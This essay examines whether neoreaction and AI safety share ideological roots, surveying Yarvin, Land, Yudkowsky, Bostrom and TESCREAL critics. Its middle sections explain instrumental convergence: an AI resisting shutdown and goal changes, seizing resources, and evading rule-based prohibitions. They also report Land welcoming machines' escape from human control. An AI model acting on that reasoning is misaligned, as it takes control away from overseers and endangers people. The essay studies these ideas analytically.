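# Neoreaction's rejection of AI alignment and the claim that it shares roots with AI safety

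## Neoreaction, AI safety and the terms of the dispute

Neoreaction (NRx, or the Dark Enlightenment) is an anti-democratic, anti-egalitarian political movement that began in 2007 with the blog of an American programmer, Curtis Yarvin. AI safety is the field that tries to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Some critics of AI safety hold that the two have common ideological origins (the shared-roots thesis). But neoreaction's best-known writers on AI reject the premises of AI safety, which is awkward for the thesis. Nick Land, a British philosopher, denies that intelligence and goals are independent and welcomes machines that escape human control, while Yarvin denies that AI poses any risk.

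### Neoreaction

Yarvin, writing as Mencius Moldbug, opened his blog in April 2007 with a post called "A Formalist Manifesto". According to emptywheel's *Introduction to Yarvin's Formalism* (2025), a commentary on the post, he treats violence as an engineering problem and leaves morality out of it. He dismisses pacifism as a solution. He also dismisses social justice, on the grounds that nobody knows how to equalise things, that equality would not last, and that achieving it would first require taking from some people to give to others. emptywheel reports that he ranks everything else, including poverty and global warming, as basically insignificant next to organised violence.

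His remedy is to settle who owns what and keep it settled. In a passage reproduced on the economics site Econlib, he writes that the formalist is "completely unconcerned with the moral legitimacy of property rights" and cares only about their stability. He then applies this to governments. He treats the United States as a corporation that owns a stretch of North America, with a title as good as any other. According to an essay in the journal boundary 2, this led him to the idea of a privatised state in the hands of "an efficient CEO monarch".

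The name came later, from outside the movement. In July 2010 the economist Arnold Kling, in a post for Econlib (2010), used "neo-reactionary" for a class of writing he described as "neoconservatism with the gloves off". His examples included Moldbug's blog and a bestseller by the conservative journalist Jonah Goldberg, and the post was prompted by Angelo Codevilla's essay on America's "ruling class". Kling's neo-reactionaries complained that American government had become *less* democratic, and at least two of them believed that most of the country was on their side. The word now means nearly the opposite, so the post dates the label but is little guide to the doctrine.

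Land applied the word to people who had given up on democracy altogether. He published his essay *The Dark Enlightenment* in instalments from 2 March to 20 July 2012, according to the *Neoreactionary Canon*, a reading list that the neoreactionary blogger Bryce Laliberte compiled in 2014 and a reader later turned into an e-book. Land presents much of the doctrine by quoting Moldbug. In the movement's own terms, the doctrine is roughly as follows.

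- **Democracy decays.** Land borrows an argument from the libertarian economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe. A hereditary king regards the country as his property and so has some reason to preserve its long-run value. An elected politician only has the use of it for a few years, and whatever he leaves behind goes to his rivals, so he has every reason to strip it.
- **Nobody can abolish the state or tie it down.** Here Moldbug parts from the libertarians he started among. Constitutions have only as much force as the people in power choose to give them, and divided powers flow back together.
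- **The real rulers are elsewhere.** Moldbug's name for the ruling power in a modern democracy is "the Cathedral". Its creed is progressivism, which he regards as a form of Protestant Christianity that has dropped God, and Land has it spreading outward from the universities of New England.
- **A state should be a company.** Moldbug calls this neocameralism. The state is "a business which owns a country"; shareholders elect a board, the board hires and fires managers, and residents are customers. They get no vote, but they can leave. Land's formula is "No voice, free exit".

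Moldbug concedes that nobody has tried the full scheme. He names Frederick the Great's Prussia, Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai as the closest examples. He also says that political freedom is "unimportant by definition when government is stable and effective".

The anti-egalitarian half of the definition covers more than voting. In a long series from 2008 that the *Canon* reprints, Moldbug denies that human populations are neurologically uniform. Land devotes much of his essay to race. Laliberte, introducing the list, promises newcomers arguments for monarchy, patriarchy, anarchy and ethno-nationalism. Nobody could hold all of these positions at once, so it is safer to treat neoreaction as a set of writers who read each other than as a party with a programme.

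None of the four political claims above is about AI or commits anyone to a view on it, so evidence of Land's and Yarvin's views on AI must come from what they wrote about it.

### The founders of AI safety

AI safety, in the sense used here, started earlier. In June 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length document on how to design an AI that would remain benevolent to humans even after it had far surpassed them (Yudkowsky, 2001). The publisher was the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2009 he founded LessWrong, a forum for essays on clear thinking where AI was a constant subject. Members of the community around his writings and the forum call themselves rationalists.

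The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the same worries in academic work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Most later writers, including Land, use the definitions in Bostrom's 2012 paper on the motives of artificial agents, though Land uses them when attacking them.

By 2026 the field extends far beyond this circle to AI companies' safety teams, government institutes, universities and independent testing groups. Much of its work concerns systems already in use, and researchers can do that work without having read Yudkowsky or accepted every step of the argument below.

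Yudkowsky's document came out almost six years before Yarvin's manifesto, so AI safety did not begin as an offshoot of neoreaction. The two movements could still have drawn on something older, and they could later have attracted readers from the same places.

### The argument that neoreactionaries dispute

Suppose a firm builds an AI whose only final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake rather than as a step toward another, is to make as many paperclips as possible. The argument AI safety's founders give for worrying about such a machine has several steps, and Land and Yarvin attack different ones.

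The argument begins with the *intelligence explosion*, rapid growth in capability once AI systems improve themselves. The paperclip machine is good at programming and can reprogram itself, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next. Yudkowsky added that an AI can take on more hardware and that transistors are far faster than neurons. He concluded that AIs might pass the human level by an enormous margin, and "very quickly by the standards of human timescales".

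The *orthogonality thesis* holds that intelligence and final goals are independent. Bostrom (2012) states in *The Superintelligent Will* that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", so we can't count on a mind far above ours to see that paperclips are a silly thing to want. The thesis depends on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A machine can be superb at all three and use them to make paperclips.

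Bostrom notes some weak exceptions to the thesis. A very stupid system may have no room for complicated motives, and an intelligent one with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He finds support in David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, but he does not rest the thesis on Hume. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate by themselves, a machine might reach any level of intelligence without acquiring them, or might have other desires strong enough to override them. The thesis is also compatible with objective moral facts, since a system could be very good at achieving its goals while lacking whatever faculty it takes to appreciate those facts.

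The thesis is only about what is possible. It does not imply that a paperclip maximiser is likely, and certainly not that it would be easy to give a superintelligence the goal of one's choice. Bostrom says as much in a footnote.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any final goal gives rise to the same few sub-goals, which he called the *basic AI drives*. A paperclip machine can't make paperclips once it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that, although nobody programmed it to value its own existence. It also has a reason to resist if its owners want to change its goal to staples, because it would then make fewer paperclips. More steel, money and computers would let it make more paperclips, so it has a reason to acquire them. In a later article on the site of his company, Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro applies the same reasoning to a robot whose only goal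 is to win at chess, and lists the drives as self-protection, resource acquisition, replication, goal preservation, efficiency and self-improvement.

Bostrom adopted the idea but renamed it *instrumental convergence*. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests that the machine feels an urge. He points out that people have no drive to fill in their tax returns, yet most have good reason to do so. He also allows that goal preservation has exceptions. For instance, an agent might change its own goals to convince others that it will keep a bargain.

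*Doom*, in this literature, is the expectation that superintelligence built without solving alignment would kill humanity or permanently disempower it. (Land means something else when he writes in 2012 that democracy is "doom itself".) The steps so far do not quite justify that expectation. The paperclip machine has a reason to take resources that people need and to stop them interfering, but it must also be able to do so, and careless design must be likely to produce such machines. Bostrom asserts both. He says that superintelligent agents "could be extremely powerful" and that an AI with a simple goal like paperclips would be easier to build than one with human-like values. The second assertion makes doom the default outcome rather than only a possible one, and his paper gives much less argument for it than for orthogonality.

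If a capable machine resists changes to its goals, its makers have to get the goals right beforehand. This reasoning leads to *Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky's early name for a superintelligence designed to remain benevolent to humans. The usual term today is *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or humanity intend.

Omohundro shows why a list of prohibitions will not work. In his example, an AI has learned to raise money by robbing people at cash machines. If its makers give it an aversion to standing within ten feet of a cash machine, it can rob people from just beyond that distance. If they forbid it to take things by force, it can hire someone else to do it. Yudkowsky rejected another shortcut, keeping the AI limited or feeding it false beliefs, because he thought it might work for a while but would then fail utterly.

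The argument breaks in different places depending on which part one denies.

| What one denies | What falls | What one may still believe |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | The hurry. People could notice the paperclip goal and correct it while the machine is still weaker than they are. | Badly chosen goals do harm, as other faulty machines do. |
| Orthogonality | The picture of a superintelligence that goes on wanting paperclips. | Its goals will be good ones, or they will be its own and nothing to do with ours. |
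| Basic AI drives | The inference from a harmless-sounding goal to a machine that resists shutdown and seizes resources. | Someone could still build a dangerous machine on purpose. |
| That superior intelligence brings the power to overwhelm people | Doom. The machine would like to turn the world into paperclips and cannot. | Everything above about its motives. |
| That human survival and control are worth protecting | The "hence" in "hence alignment". | The whole forecast, doom included. |

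The orthogonality row covers two kinds of doubter. Many people who doubt the thesis take comfort in the idea that a wise enough machine would be kind. Land doubts it without finding that comfort, and he belongs in the last row as well because he has no wish to keep humans in charge. The last row is easy to miss because the founders of AI safety hardly ever argue for keeping humans in charge. Yudkowsky says that "the future of humanity" is at stake and assumes his readers are in favour of it.

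### TESCREAL and the missing letter

The critics' best-known label for the surroundings of AI safety is TESCREAL, an acronym from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. Their paper bears the subtitle "Eugenics and the Promise of Utopia through Artificial General Intelligence", and DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded, collects it with related articles. The letters stand for seven movements:

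- **Transhumanism**, the project of using technology to go beyond the biological limits of human beings
- **Extropianism**, an optimistic and largely libertarian form of transhumanism from around 1990
- **Singularitarianism**, the belief that an intelligence explosion is coming and that people should work to make it go well
- **Cosmism**, a vision of humans merging with their technology and spreading through space
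- **Rationalism**, the community around Yudkowsky and LessWrong
- **Effective Altruism**, the attempt to find out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good
- **Longtermism**, the view that the very long-run future should weigh heavily in what we do now

The R in TESCREAL stands for Rationalism, and none of the letters stands for neoreaction. Someone could accept everything Gebru and Torres say about how the seven ideologies are connected and still have no reason to connect any of them with Yarvin's joint-stock monarchy. Linking neoreaction to AI safety requires a further claim, which might be about shared intellectual ancestors, people or beliefs, and each would need different evidence.

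Neoreaction's leading writers on AI reject the argument on which AI safety was founded. Which versions of the shared-roots thesis are consistent with that rejection, and what evidence would decide between them?

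## The case that AI safety and neoreaction share roots

Writers who say that AI safety and neoreaction share roots may mean any of four things, and they often switch between these meanings within a page.

| Version | What it asserts | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Common ancestry | Both movements descend from the same earlier ideas. | Their founders drew on different sources, or the shared source is so broad that half of modern politics descends from it too. |
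| Common community | Both grew among the same people, forums and donors. | Few people or donors had a foot in both, or no more than had a foot in other online politics of the time. |
| Common premises | Both now rest on the same beliefs. | The leading writers on one side reject beliefs that the other side's argument needs. |
| Recruitment | Rationalist spaces turned readers into neoreactionaries. | Neoreactionaries already had their politics when they arrived, or picked them up somewhere else. |

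One person's history can support one version of the shared-roots claim and count against another. A programmer might start reading LessWrong in 2010 because AI worries him, follow a link to Yarvin's blog and be a monarchist by 2012. His history would be evidence that neoreaction drew recruits from LessWrong, but not evidence about where Yudkowsky or Yarvin got their ideas. If he stopped worrying about AI along the way, it would also be weak evidence against the claim that the two movements share premises. Common ancestry doesn't imply agreement either, since Stalin and Trotsky became enemies though both traced their politics to Lenin.

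Recruitment could explain where some neoreactionaries came from. But it also can't explain where AI safety came from, because AI safety is older than neoreaction.

### From Roko's basilisk to the Dark Enlightenment

Shuja Haider touches on all four versions in one essay, *The Darkness at the End of the Tunnel* (Viewpoint Magazine, 2017). He starts with a thought experiment, now called Roko's basilisk, that a user named Roko posted on LessWrong on 23 July 2010. A future superintelligence might wish that it had come into existence sooner, so it could reward everyone who had worked to build it. It could also punish anyone who had known about the prospect and not helped, by re-creating them in a simulation and torturing them forever. The threat only works on people who have heard of it, so reading the post was supposed to put the reader in danger. Yudkowsky answered the next day, partly in capital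 letters, attacking Roko's reasoning and complaining that airing the idea gave future machines more of a motive for blackmail.

Haider connects this to neoreaction in several ways, one of which is intellectual ancestry. He calls transhumanism the "primordial soup" of the basilisk, since the story only frightens people who already think that a machine could bring them back from the dead. His example is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who stores his late father's possessions so that a superintelligent computer can one day reconstruct his father from them.

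The basilisk story, in which something that does not exist yet causes people to build it, resembles an idea of Land's. In the mid-1990s he had coined a word for that kind of causation, *hyperstition*, which means roughly a fiction that makes itself true. He had also described the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space". Haider comments that for Land the basilisk was already here.

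The resemblance is real, but Land was writing this at the University of Warwick well over a decade before LessWrong existed, so he can't have taken it from there. By Haider's own account, his sources were Gilles Deleuze, Félix Guattari and Jean-François Lyotard, French philosophers whom few people associate with Yudkowsky. Any common source for Land and the rationalists must be older than both. Science fiction is a plausible candidate, though it also influenced a great many other people.

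The claim of shared roots fits Yarvin even less well on this evidence. Haider names the Victorian essayist Thomas Carlyle and the free-market economists Ludwig von Mises and Murray Rothbard as Yarvin's influences, and none was a transhumanist. Yarvin published his manifesto two years before LessWrong opened, on a general-interest blog where he had been a regular commenter. Haider notes that Kling called Yarvin "neo-reactionary" in the same week as Roko's post, but the timing is a coincidence.

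The essay is stronger on recruitment. Haider quotes a guide to the alt-right that Allum Bokhari and Milo Yiannopoulos wrote for the right-wing site Breitbart, which says that neoreactionaries "appeared quite by accident, growing from debates on LessWrong.com". The movement cannot have begun that way, because Yarvin's blog is older than the forum, but the claim could be true of many of his later readers. Haider also names Michael Anissimov, a former media director of MIRI who became a neoreactionary writer. Haider quotes Yudkowsky as saying, "I am actively hostile to neoreaction". This counts against the idea that Yudkowsky and Yarvin agree, but it doesn't weaken the recruitment claim, because a movement can draw recruits from a forum whose founder detests it.

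Haider identifies a belief about history as a common premise. Land is the best-known right-wing proponent of *accelerationism*, which in his version holds that capitalism and technology should be left to speed up until they escape human direction. Haider sees a kinship with singularitarians, since both look to the exponential growth of technology for the next stage of the human species. Land and the young Yudkowsky did share that premise. But the same essay describes a 2017 conference on AI principles at Asilomar in California as an assembly of the "Human Security System", Land's name for society's defences against a merger with machines. Haider therefore places people who try to make AI safe among Land's enemies, even while arguing for shared roots.

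Elizabeth Sandifer's book *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, whose title refers to the same thought experiment, reads Yudkowsky, Yarvin and Land together. Her literary and philosophical approach can reveal similarities that a list of who met whom would miss. It is mainly relevant to whether they share premises, or at least habits of thought, such as following an argument wherever it leads. It can't establish descent, since a critic can usefully read Marx beside Darwin without showing that either got his ideas from the other.

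### Gebru and Torres on eugenics and AGI

The common-ancestry claim has much better support in the work of Gebru and Torres, although they weren't trying to explain neoreaction. In their 2024 paper for *First Monday*, they ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities at least as broad as a person's. They trace this goal to values rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition, according to DAIR's summary of the paper.

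The line of descent begins with the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru and Torres call modern transhumanism a second wave of eugenics, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a popular guide to the paper. States imposed the first wave, but in the second, individuals choose to improve their own bodies and minds. The next link is the Extropy Institute, which Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1988. Extropians believed that intelligence could expand without limit and that free markets, not governments, should steer the future. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were active Extropians in the 1990s.

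The Extropian mailing list matters more for the thesis than anything in the basilisk story, because it involved the founders of AI safety and predates Yarvin's blog by a decade. Globaia reports that Gebru and Torres cite messages from 1996 in which leading figures on the list ranked races by "intelligence", while other members worried that the press would brand transhumanists as racists or neo-Nazis. Bostrom wrote one of these messages, which Torres reproduces in the Truthdig article *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*. In it, Bostrom recommends "unabashed objectivity" on the subject to other readers of the list but warns that outsiders would hear only hatred. He apologised for the email in 2023.

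Yudkowsky was "on the side of the machines" in his youth, according to the magazine Arc, and he founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 hoping to bring on the Singularity that an intelligence explosion would produce. On this account, he once wanted much the same thing that Land wants, and later changed his mind.

Gebru and Torres also argue from overlapping membership. Globaia lists eighteen people as figures in the seven movements. Bostrom appears under four of them (transhumanism, Extropianism, Effective Altruism and longtermism). Yudkowsky and the institute he founded each appear under three, the institute once under its old name. This overlap makes it hard to treat the seven as unrelated, but whether they form one ideology is a separate question. Globaia warns in its guide that not everyone associated with the movements holds all the views, and that many people who work on AI do not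 know how close they are to them.

The seven movements also share goals. They mostly look forward to a future of superintelligent machines and people who have outgrown their biology, which by one of Bostrom's estimates might include 10⁵⁸ digital people. A technology that could deliver this could also kill everyone. Gebru and Torres argue that this fear does not stop believers from building AGI, because each group concludes that it should build AGI first. Gebru and Torres therefore put people who warn about AI in the same bundle as people who sell it, a point Torres has made separately about "boosters" and "doomers".

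The last part of the argument is about the value these movements place on intelligence. In a 2002 paper Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the worry that less intelligent people have more children, among the risks to humanity's future. The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a system for scoring people that, according to a former member of the movement, would deduct points from a candidate with an average IQ of 100. Critics and rationalists disagree about how much such talk of IQ proves, but it does at least show that some people near AI safety were ranking human beings by a measure the first eugenicists also used.

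Neither Land nor Yarvin is among the eighteen people, though a guide for a general audience may leave out someone mentioned only in passing. Anyone who cites Gebru and Torres to connect AI safety with neoreaction has to argue separately that neoreaction also descends from eugenics.

The step is plausible. Haider describes a theory that Land calls "hyperracism". Land thinks the important divisions run along socioeconomic status, which he considers a good proxy for IQ. He expects a "genetically self-filtering elite" to form, and space colonisation to filter it further. This vision is eugenic by any ordinary definition, and a reader of the Extropian list in 1996 could easily have followed it.

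Haider, however, traces neoreactionaries' ideas about race to *The Bell Curve*, the 1994 book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray, which the liberal magazine *The New Republic* excerpted, and to the journalist Steve Sailer, who took the phrase "human biodiversity" from an anthropologist who rejects its racial use. The Extropians play no part in this account. Haider concludes that neoreactionaries pushed to an extreme what respectable magazines had already printed. Gebru and Torres also find leading rationalists citing Murray with approval, so he is a better candidate for a recent common source than Huxley. But hundreds of thousands of people bought Murray's book, and early eugenics had socialist and liberal supporters as well as conservative ones, so descent from either is weak evidence that these two movements are especially closely related.

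Scholars still trace a eugenic lineage, now to today's AI safety field. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) cites Gebru and Torres for the view that much of the field's intellectual lineage goes back to first-wave eugenics. Silva and Oduro argue that this explains what the field leaves out. In their view, if only extinction or mass death counts as a catastrophe, harm to Black people will never qualify, however severe.

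They tested the second half of that argument by using language models to classify 69,290 papers, by title and abstract, from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none made it a central subject. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

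These figures are good evidence that the field neglects race, but poor evidence of why. Only 254 papers in the whole collection focused on race, and more than half of those appeared at three ethics conferences. Researchers in the rest of machine learning, most of whom have no connection with the Extropians, therefore rarely write about race either. Silva and Oduro take the claim of a eugenic lineage from Gebru and Torres without testing it.

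### TESCREAL and the tech right

Journalists have been more willing to connect TESCREAL with right-wing politics. Dave Troy, in *Understanding TESCREAL* (2023), an article for the Washington Spectator, calls the bundle the "weird ideologies" behind Silicon Valley's rightward turn. His main argument is that the seven ideologies attract contrarian young men and so tend to occur alongside other male-dominated movements that are reactionary and misogynistic. He names men's rights activists, pick-up artists and Men Going Their Own Way. Troy is claiming that these movements share a community, but he offers no figures or named individuals to support this.

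Troy also says that TESCREAL's proponents reason from an authoritarian premise, that the ends justify the means, because in their view anyone who stands in their way endangers billions of future beings. His example is Yudkowsky, who he says believes "that we should bomb data centers" to stop AI. Willingness to use state force against a technology is compatible with ordinary arms control as well as authoritarian politics, and it has no particular connection to monarchy or to states that run as companies.

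Third, Troy's article connects TESCREAL with Eurasianism, a Russian nationalist doctrine, and with Vladimir Putin's agenda. The connection relies on the C in the acronym, which stands for cosmism. Troy takes this to mean the ideas of Russian thinkers such as Nikolai Fyodorov and Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, which matter to Russian nationalists. Globaia, following Gebru and Torres, instead dates the cosmism in the acronym to a 2010 manifesto by Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher. The newer cosmists may owe something to the older ones, but being influenced by a rocket pioneer like Tsiolkovsky is very different from supporting Putin.

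Troy's article, which people sometimes cite in support of the shared-roots thesis, supports a broader claim about TESCREAL and the right. He never mentions neoreaction, Yarvin or Land.

Vagle's (2025) guest post on a law blog, *Taking the Politics of Technology Seriously*, traces a path from libertarianism through transhumanism and anarcho-capitalism to theories of the singularity. It says that these ideas, taken to their logical conclusions, "merge well with fascist and neoreactionary philosophies". It then lists the Dark Enlightenment, rationalism, neoreaction and TESCREAL together as movements whose writers want to dismantle the "Cathedral" and put a CEO-monarch in charge. This is the strongest version of the common-premises claim. It is accurate about Yarvin but wrong about rationalists in general, since the community's founder openly opposes the people who hold those views. Vagle's first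 point is more defensible, because the path some people took from libertarianism to neoreaction may pass through transhumanism even if others on it stopped short of neoreaction.

By 2026 popular writers were treating the connection as familiar. Third Bit's *Technofascism* (2026) opens with Peter Thiel, the billionaire co-founder of PayPal, addressing the 2016 Republican convention after years of funding Yarvin. Citing Gebru and Torres, the post then presents TESCREAL as the cluster of beliefs that dominates the most politically active part of the technology industry. Jacobin's *Silicon Valley Is Drifting Farther and Farther Right* (2026) describes a wealthy right-wing intelligentsia that does intellectual work for some of the world's most open reactionaries.

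Some people on the right have accepted the TESCREAL label. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen for a while described himself on Twitter as a "TESCREAList", as Torres (2023) noted in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. RealClearBooks' *The First Tech Right* (2025) credits the right-wing writer Richard Hanania with coining "tech right" for the technology magnates, Andreessen among them, who moved toward Donald Trump. Hanania writes in *Understanding the Tech Right* that TESCREAL as its critics describe it "is not too far off from my worldview".

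These admissions are good evidence that TESCREAL and the tech right overlap, because they come from people with no interest in helping Gebru and Torres. But TESCREAL covers both Yudkowsky and Andreessen, who is among the best-known opponents of AI safety, so the overlap could consist entirely of people who think AI safety is nonsense. The tech right is also distinct from neoreaction, and most of its members have never called for a monarchy.

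Thiel is the most plausible link between AI safety and neoreaction. Globaia lists him as a major funder of Rationalism, and Morris, in *What Is TESCREALism?*, calls the whole discussion of existential risk from AI "substantially Peter Thiel-funded". Haider identifies him as an investor in Urbit, Yarvin's software company, though investing in the company is somewhat different from funding Yarvin's blogging. The strength of the link depends on how much Thiel gave and when.

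### The combined argument

None of these writers puts the whole case together. With the weaker claims left out, the best version would go roughly like this.

1. In the 1990s the Extropians combined a hope for superhuman intelligence with libertarian economics, and some of their leading members ranked human groups by intelligence.
2. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who later founded AI safety, were active Extropians, and Yudkowsky at first wanted to hasten the arrival of superintelligence.
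3. Neoreactionaries drew on some of the same material. Yarvin came out of libertarian economics, both he and Land believe in inherited differences of intelligence between human groups, and Land thinks that history is heading for a machine singularity.
4. LessWrong brought such subjects to a large readership, and some of its readers, along with at least one former member of MIRI's staff, became neoreactionaries.
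5. Thiel put money into both Yudkowsky's circle and Yarvin's company.
6. Movements with this much in common in their sources, readers and donors tend to keep a common outlook. Here it is the belief that intelligence is what matters most about a person, and that a small and very clever group should settle the future for everyone else.
7. So AI safety and neoreaction have common ideological origins, and their disagreement about whether to control superintelligent machines is a quarrel between relatives.

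The argument doesn't depend on Yudkowsky liking Yarvin, or on either movement having founded the other. Nothing Land or Yarvin has written about AI changes who subscribed to a mailing list in 1996 or which companies Thiel invested in. Premise 6 is easier to challenge because it concerns what people on each side believe now, so their writings on AI can contradict it.

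## The case that rejecting alignment breaks the link

People who hold the same beliefs about AI and reason from them correctly should agree on whether to keep superintelligent machines under human control. The founders of AI safety thought few things mattered more than keeping that control, while Land welcomes the machines' escape from it and Yarvin sees no danger to guard against. So the two sides can't hold the same beliefs about AI. An opponent of the shared-roots thesis might then conclude that anything else they share is superficial.

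The first conclusion follows from the disagreement, but the second doesn't, because one differing belief is enough to produce opposite advice. Two doctors can agree on what a drug does, how often it works and what it costs, and still disagree about prescribing it because only one of them thinks another year of life is worth constant nausea. How much the disagreement over AI damages the thesis therefore depends on which beliefs the two sides don't share.

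Land disputes orthogonality and sees no reason to keep humans in charge, while Yarvin denies that the danger exists. It is therefore a little misleading to say that neoreaction rejects alignment, because it has no doctrine on the subject. The two men agree about democracy but disagree about AI, though both of their views leave little need for alignment research.

The argument also assumes that controlling AI is a central question for both movements. It is central to AI safety, but neoreactionaries are mainly concerned with who should rule. If the two movements disagreed only about AI, the disagreement would be weak evidence against shared roots, just as a dispute over vivisection would be between two socialist parties.

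They also disagree about who should rule. Yudkowsky only declared his hostility to neoreaction, but Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and probably the rationalists' best-known writer after Yudkowsky, gave his reasons at length. In 2013 he published a long, sympathetic summary of the reactionary case on his blog, Slate Star Codex, followed in October by an even longer rebuttal, "The Anti-Reactionary FAQ". In the rebuttal he checked reactionary claims, many of them from Anissimov, MIRI's former media director, against the historical record. For example, he answered the claim that kings provide stable government by pointing to the rebellions and disputed successions that real kings faced.

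The FAQ is about politics, so it contains the disagreement that is missing from the argument from AI. Alexander wrote about politics and AI together a year later in "Meditations on Moloch", an essay about competition that destroys what the competitors care about. He discussed Land's view that such competitive forces win in the end and that going along with them is wiser. He answered that people should build a superintelligence that shares human values and let it stop those forces.

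These writings are good evidence of what Alexander and Yudkowsky believe, but weaker evidence of what their readers believe, since some may have found the summary more persuasive than the rebuttal. The rebuttal is also as long as a short book, which suggests that Alexander had already encountered the movement.

### Critics of the TESCREAL label

Some of the best-known objections to Gebru and Torres come from people who weren't writing about neoreaction. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the blogger Ozy Brennan argues that Torres rarely separates what people believe from the premises of the conversations they join, and so writes as if anyone who holds one of the seven ideas holds them all. Brennan's counterexample is an effective altruist who worries about advanced AI but doesn't accept transhumanism or Extropianism. Brennan adds that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven.

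The same reasoning applies more strongly to neoreaction. If people can worry about AI without having to accept transhumanism, they can certainly use the same forum as a transhumanist without having to support monarchy.

But Brennan also grants the critics that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share four assumptions, even though Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely and Andreessen thinks that people who delay it are responsible for deaths. Both men assume that human minds aren't special, that the future will get very strange very quickly, that AI is among the technologies that will decide how it goes, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Similarly, a medieval peasant who listened to Republicans and Democrats would notice that both believe in elections.

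Land plainly holds the first three of these assumptions. Yarvin is harder to place, because he sees no danger in AI and may therefore not expect it to decide much. So Brennan, who set out to defend rationalists from Torres, describes how two people can disagree completely about AI while sharing most of their premises. Opponents of the shared-roots thesis can use Brennan's distinction between beliefs and premises only if they also accept the four assumptions.

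The sociologist and longtime transhumanist James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh argue in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023) that Gebru and Torres have built something close to a conspiracy theory by drawing connections between people who share an interest in the future. They say each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing, which the acronym leaves out. Hughes and Sennesh share some of Gebru and Torres's criticisms, particularly of the technology elite, and want the left to have its own futurism.

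Some first-hand testimony supports this. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, an interview with Torres, the writer R. U. Sirius (2023) recalls editing a magazine for the main transhumanist organisation from 2007 to 2010. When he warned his new colleagues that he was a leftist with a libertarian streak, one replied that he was too, and another wasn't sure about the libertarian streak. He says many of the people involved at the time thought of themselves as mainstream liberals.

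Torres accepts this. Torres tells Sirius that the label is supposed to "gesture at the worst aspects" of the movements because those aspects have become the most influential, and that Hughes, a democratic socialist, has had little influence compared with Bostrom. This may well be true, and it is a reasonable way to choose whom to criticise, but it is a poor way to trace an idea's lineage because anyone who follows only the reactionary descendants will miss the others. The liberals of 2007 inherited as much from the Extropians as anyone did, and they didn't become neoreactionaries.

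### Where the ideas came from

Opponents of the thesis can also point out that the founders on each side read different books. The worry about superintelligence goes back at least to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In 1965 he predicted an intelligence explosion and wrote that the machine that set it off would be the last invention anyone needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

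Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea its popular form. Sirius credits him as the first to suggest a Singularity after which machines would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to worms. Yudkowsky learned of the idea through Vinge as a teenager and then joined the Extropians.

Land began with the ideas of Deleuze, Guattari and Lyotard. The journalist Matthew d'Ancona, in *Nick Land the dark magus of AI*, quotes his 1994 prediction that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". At Warwick, Land and the cultural theorist Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), which was already preoccupied with AI. According to Spike Art Magazine, the group later cut its ties with the university and retreated to a flat in Leamington Spa. The magazine says Land then moved to Shanghai and resurfaced among neoreactionary bloggers in the 2010s.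 His views on machines therefore predate neoreaction and can be explained without it.

Yarvin drew on different sources again. Kris Yotam's wiki entry on the movement, *Dark Enlightenment*, lists them as libertarianism, Austrian economics, Hoppe and Carlyle, which fits Haider's account.

The separation is only partial. Free-market economics is part of both Yarvin's background and the Extropians'. Land was also writing about a "technocapital singularity" in 1994, a year after Vinge's best-known essay on the singularity. He may have taken the word from Vinge, but Deleuze and Guattari had also used it, in a sense borrowed from mathematics.

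In *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969), the historian Quentin Skinner set out a test for claims that one writer influenced another. A historian should show that their doctrines really are similar, that the later writer couldn't have found the doctrine anywhere else, and that the similarity is very unlikely to be chance. Skinner thought few of the influences claimed in histories of political thought would pass.

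Most of the resemblances between neoreaction and AI safety fail on the second condition. In *Viewpoint Magazine*, Haider calls the name "Dark Enlightenment" a "distorted echo" of Yudkowsky's vision, but philosophers had been attacking the Enlightenment by name for generations, and Land had a doctorate on its critics. Belief in inherited differences in intelligence also fails, because neoreactionaries could have found it in *The Bell Curve*. Land's criticism of orthogonality is the exception, because the term is Bostrom's and Land must have got it from him or from someone who had read him. But this shows only what Land was reading when he attacked the thesis, long after he had formed his own views.

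Skinner also warned against describing a past event by what it led to. Historians used to say that Petrarch opened the Renaissance when he climbed Mont Ventoux, but Petrarch can't have intended that. A historian would risk the same mistake by reading the alignment problem into Good's remark about a docile machine, or the beginnings of neoreaction into the Extropian mailing list of 1996. The people on that list couldn't have meant to contribute to a movement that began eleven years later, though some of what they wrote may have reached it.

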